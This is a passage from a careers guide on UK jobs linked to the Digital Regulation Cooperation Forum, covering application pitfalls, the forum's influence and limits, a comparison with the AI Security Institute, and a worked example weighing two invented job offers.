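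She could still apply, since employers do not always find someone who meets every criterion. Her cover letter should focus mostly on the joint report, and should describe what she negotiated rather than just claim excellent negotiation skills. The charity wanted a ban on using postcodes in credit scoring, the university thought the evidence too weak for one, and she got both to accept a recommendation for regular bias tests. Having done this with two organisations, she could plausibly help four regulators agree.

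A job like the ICO's Senior Policy Officer would suit her better. Her research counts directly towards its criteria, her work on lending gives her practice with complicated rules, and she would not need a project management certificate. The Principal Policy Adviser post would be harder to get, because she has led only one substantial AI project to completion. After a year or two as a policy officer and some joint projects, she would be a much stronger candidate for the core team and could also apply for internal secondments.

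### Common mistakes

The worst mistake is to wait for a job title that mentions the DRCF, because its jobs can have general titles such as "Public Policy Associate" or "Principal Policy Adviser". It is better to set up alerts on all four regulators' sites for terms such as "AI policy", "technology policy" and "data scientist", and then search the full text of each advert for the DRCF. UKRN's *Jobs Board* also offers email alerts, but it is no substitute for the regulators' own sites. One undated version lists 18 vacancies, none at a DRCF member.

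Outsiders also waste time on secondments they are not eligible for. In spring 2026 UKRN publicly advertised a two-year secondment as a manager in its own team, with a note in capitals that only staff of its member regulators could apply. The board lists such posts alongside ordinary vacancies, so it is worth checking the contract type and the first few lines of the advert before starting an application.

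Ofcom's adverts close at 00:01 on the closing date, so applications for a job closing on Monday 30 March have to be in by Sunday night. The ICO and Ofcom have both warned that they may close a vacancy early if they get too many applications.

The ICO allows candidates to use AI as a tool in their applications, but their examples must be true and come from their own experience. It may withdraw an application that presents AI-generated ideas or experiences as the candidate's own. A generic letter would also be a poor choice, because the 1,000-word limit for the ICO's Principal Policy Adviser and Head of AI posts left little room for anything except evidence.

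## Judging whether a post is worth taking

A candidate can see the salary and contract terms in a job offer, but will find it harder to judge how much influence the post carries, what they would learn, how closely the work relates to the AI risks they care about, and what jobs it could lead to. There is some published evidence on all four, but much of it comes from the DRCF or from people who work closely with it.

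### Influence

The DRCF cannot settle a dispute between its members. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in *Digital regulation* (2021), saw the forum as modest progress but worried that it had no reliable way to resolve conflicts. One example was encryption, which protects users' privacy but can make it harder to protect children. A privacy regulator and an online safety regulator could easily want opposite things from the same messaging service. Stephen Almond, then a director at the ICO, told the committee that there was "no process whereby we can overrule one regulator within the grouping". Another witness, Elena Abrusci, warned that without an independent chair the more powerful regulators might dominate. The committee also saw a risk that technology companies would play regulators off against one another.

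The committee wanted Parliament to turn the DRCF into a statutory Digital Regulation Board that could direct its member regulators. An independent chair, accountable to Parliament, would lead the board alongside other independent members. The regulators would have legal duties to consult and cooperate with each other, and could share their powers.

The government refused in March 2022. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, it said that a board with such powers might "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability" and would make trade-offs that the government and Parliament ought to make. The minister Lord Parkinson repeated the refusal in a debate that July, adding that informal bodies can move faster than statutory ones. In the same speech, published in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation* (2022), he listed the narrower measures that the government preferred.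 Ofcom could share more information with other regulators, and the ICO and the CMA's Digital Markets Unit would have new duties to consult them. These measures were closer to what the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom had suggested in April 2021, when they acknowledged that a voluntary approach might have limits.

The government had a point, because how much privacy to give up for children's safety is a political choice, and it would be odd for an appointed board to make it. But Parliament cannot rule on every product, so in practice the regulators have to negotiate, and any one of them can hold up a joint position indefinitely by refusing to compromise.

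Parliament has discussed cooperation between regulators again since the 2022 debate. In February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence from Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which is not a DRCF member, at its hearing *Human rights and the regulation of AI*. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* describes calls there for closer cooperation and more funding. Those calls fall well short of a new Digital Regulation Board, but the committee's inquiry could still lead to proposals that affect the DRCF, so its latest report is worth reading before an interview.

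The DRCF's missing powers matter to someone choosing a job mostly because they determine whom that person would have to persuade. Each member regulator can enforce the law without the others' permission, as the CMA could have done over Meta's Muse. A core team member can influence all four regulators, but only by persuading them. A policy officer at one regulator works closer to the people who decide on enforcement, though usually several grades below them and on one area of law.

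A good question to ask at interview is which recent decision the team's work changed, and who made it. If the interviewer can name only publications, the post probably has little influence, or has influence that is slow and hard to trace.

The DRCF estimates a saving of £200,000 per regulator in a list of highlights, with no calculation beside the figure. The joint AI research in 2024/25 included surveys of 4,000 consumers and of 750 developers and users of generative AI.

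If four regulators equally split the cost of research that each would otherwise have bought alone, a saving of £200,000 each implies a total cost of about £267,000. A regulator that would not have bought the research saved nothing and spent about £67,000 on it. The true saving could therefore be well below the estimate, and even an accurate figure would not measure whether the research changed any policy.

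### What the work teaches

Philip Schlesinger and Martin Kretschmer, two academics at the University of Glasgow, studied the DRCF by conducting in-depth interviews and exchanging ideas with its staff. *Researching the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF)* summarises their 2026 article for the journal *Policy & Internet*. Fieldwork inside regulators is still rare, and Schlesinger and Kretschmer credit their access to long contact with regulatory bodies, interviewees' confidence in their research ethics, and discretion.

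They conclude that the DRCF has shown that separate statutory agencies can work across their boundaries and share knowledge. They describe it as the "collective agent" of the four regulators and argue that dividing regulation strictly by sector no longer suits digital markets. Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Ireland have adopted related models.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn how regulators cooperate, but it is weaker evidence about the jobs. The summary deals with organisations, not with whether individual staff gained skills or promotions. The research also depended on the DRCF's goodwill for access, which may have made it easier to hear from people who think the forum works than from those who left disappointed. Interviews at one forum cannot show whether the same people would have learned more elsewhere.

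The research is also unfinished. The pair's 2025 working paper is subtitled "A Research Note on Work in Progress", and *Regulatory Innovation* (2025), a page from their research centre, CREATe, lists the project as running from 2023 to 2028. The Arts and Humanities Research Council funds the work, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research on digital regulation* (2025).

Notes from a regulators' roundtable, which CREATe published in the DRCF's fourth year, give a better idea of what a core team member would practise. According to the notes, cooperation needs "deep commitment from the top down and lots of interrelationships". Someone in the core team would learn whom to call at each regulator, what each one worries about, and how to get all four to approve a draft. Those skills are valuable in UK regulation and in countries that have copied the model, but a software company may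 not pay much for them.

In 2024/25 the DRCF worked on AI, fraud, digital identity, synthetic media and quantum technologies, and ran webinars for the regulators' staff. It also helps lead an international network of similar forums. A generalist might love this variety, but a machine learning engineer could spend two years editing papers and leave with weaker technical skills than before.

Technical candidates should also ask who would review their work. Witnesses told the Lords committee in 2021 that regulators struggled to match technology companies' salaries, and that cybersecurity specialists were especially hard to recruit. The regulators have hired more specialists since, but a data scientist will still learn less as the only one on a team than as one of ten.

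### Distance from the most severe risks

Some applicants come to AI regulation because they worry about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or developers losing control of an AI system. For them, the obvious alternative is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The DRCF's members apply existing law to the ways firms and consumers use AI, while AISI tests frontier models, the most advanced ones, for dangerous capabilities. A government press release reposted by UKPOL cites AISI's finding that advanced systems are rapidly getting better at complex cyberattacks. An AISI researcher might build a simulated computer network, let a model try to break into it, and measure how far it gets. Someone in the DRCF's core team might instead find out why two regulators disagree about a paragraph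 on consent.

AISI therefore needs many machine learning researchers and engineers, and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity. It also employs policy and operations staff, so candidates without a technical background may still find a role there. Core team adverts have instead asked for skills in project management, communications and negotiation. The four regulators hire both technical and non-technical staff, but their data scientists mostly examine products and markets, and seldom test what new frontier models can do.

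The argument for coordination work starts with the UK's lack of a general AI law. A 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq noted that an AI bill looked unlikely in that May's King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme of new laws, and that this had made the DRCF important. At least 13 UK regulators have remits that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it. If they do not coordinate, a harmful product can go unchecked, or a firm can get contradictory instructions and ignore the less convenient one. *Collaborative Oversight*, a 2025 essay on digital regulators' forums, suggests that such forums could come close to a "whole of government" approach.

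But the DRCF includes only four of those regulators, much of its output is research and guidance, and its joint statements can be too general to help a firm.

A more serious objection is that the whole field is too far from the most severe risks. Those risks can arise while a company is training a model, before any consumer has seen it, or when the model is used by criminals, whom consumer law won't deter. No DRCF member has the job of deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to train or release. Meta could give Muse fair terms and clear privacy settings, and the regulators would still not know whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack. Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, told the Lords committee in 2021 that there was a "huge void in regulation" of AI, and data protection and consumer law fill only part of it.

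The best reply is that AISI can discover a danger but cannot fine a company for ignoring it. If Parliament ever gives a public body powers over frontier models, that body will need people who have used legal powers against large technology firms. They would know how to get information from a reluctant company and how to write a requirement that its lawyers cannot easily get around. The regulators' work on agents also involves questions of control on a smaller scale, such as when software must stop and ask a person. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on a law that does not yet exist and on the person later moving to the body that enforces it.

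So someone whose main concern is catastrophic risk, and who can get a research post at AISI, should normally prefer it. A lawyer or policy specialist with the same concern could still sensibly choose a regulator, ideally a team that investigates firms or audits their systems. It would help to set a date, perhaps two years ahead, for deciding whether the experience is leading towards frontier AI. This objection has little force for someone who cares most about unfair credit decisions, scams or the misuse of personal data, because regulators do much of the work on those problems.

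### Where former staff have gone

The career of Gill Whitehead, the DRCF's first chief executive, is the easiest to follow. A peer mentioned in the 2022 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament that Whitehead came from industry. Whitehead joined in late 2021, according to the DRCF's *Plan of work for 2022 to 2023* (2022). By April 2023 the DRCF had announced Kate Jones as its new head. Whitehead moved to Ofcom that year to lead its online safety group, as Parliament was completing the Online Safety Act.

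Whitehead's move to Ofcom suggests that running the DRCF can prepare somebody for a senior job at a member regulator, but it is weak evidence about anyone else's prospects. Whitehead was already an experienced executive and might have got the Ofcom job without the DRCF. Jones was still chief executive in November 2026, so there is no second departure to compare. Even a handful of such cases would mislead, because people who go on to prominent jobs are the easiest to find. Nobody would announce that a project manager had returned to their old job at the FCA or left regulation.

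A candidate can gather better evidence in an afternoon by looking up former core team members on LinkedIn. Some may list Ofcom or the ICO as their employer and mention the DRCF only in the job description, so searching for the forum's full name as well as its initials may find more of them. The candidate can then work out what share of all the people found moved to the kind of job the candidate wants, though ten profiles would still be a small and skewed sample. The hiring manager should also be able to say, without naming anyone, what the last two or three people in the post did next. If nobody knows, the team may not pay much attention to its staff's careers.

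### Two offers compared

Suppose Beth, the invented think tank researcher from the previous section, keeps managing projects until she has the three years' experience she lacked. She then gets two offers at similar salaries. One is a two-year post as a project manager in the DRCF's core team, with Ofcom as her employer. The other is a permanent post as an AI policy adviser at the Information Commission. She asks both managers how their staff spent the past month and fills in this table.

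| Test | Core team, two years | Information Commission, permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on AI | About 50%, with the rest on fraud and digital identity | About 80%, with the rest on general policy requests |
| Decision power | Sets timetables and negotiates drafts, but cannot make a regulator agree | Advises the people who approve guidance and enforcement, but does not decide herself |
| Breadth | Four regulators and some contact with forums abroad | Mostly data protection, with an occasional joint project |
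| Security | Ends after 24 months, with no promise of another job | No end date |
| Next step | Contacts at all four regulators, but she must start applying after about 18 months | Promotion, a move to another regulator, or a secondment to the DRCF |

Over two years, Beth would get about 12 months of AI work in the core team post and about 19 in the permanent post. She wouldn't take decisions in either, but at the Information Commission her advice would go to people who can act on it without asking three other organisations. The core team is clearly better for breadth, which might outweigh the rest if she wanted to run programmes across government.

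She wants to work on AI in lending, so she should take the permanent post. It would also let her try the core team later on secondment, with an employer to return to. If she joined the core team first, she would give up that security and have to hope that a suitable permanent vacancy appeared in the right six months.

Two facts could change the answer. Ofcom might promise in writing to move her into a permanent role after the two years, much as the ICO did in its 2022 advert for a Delivery Manager. That would remove most of the difference in job security, and she could then choose based on the work alone. Or she might learn that the title "AI policy adviser" overstates the job, and that the last person in the post spent most of the week answering routine correspondence. To find out, she should ask to speak to someone who does the job now, as well as the hiring manager.
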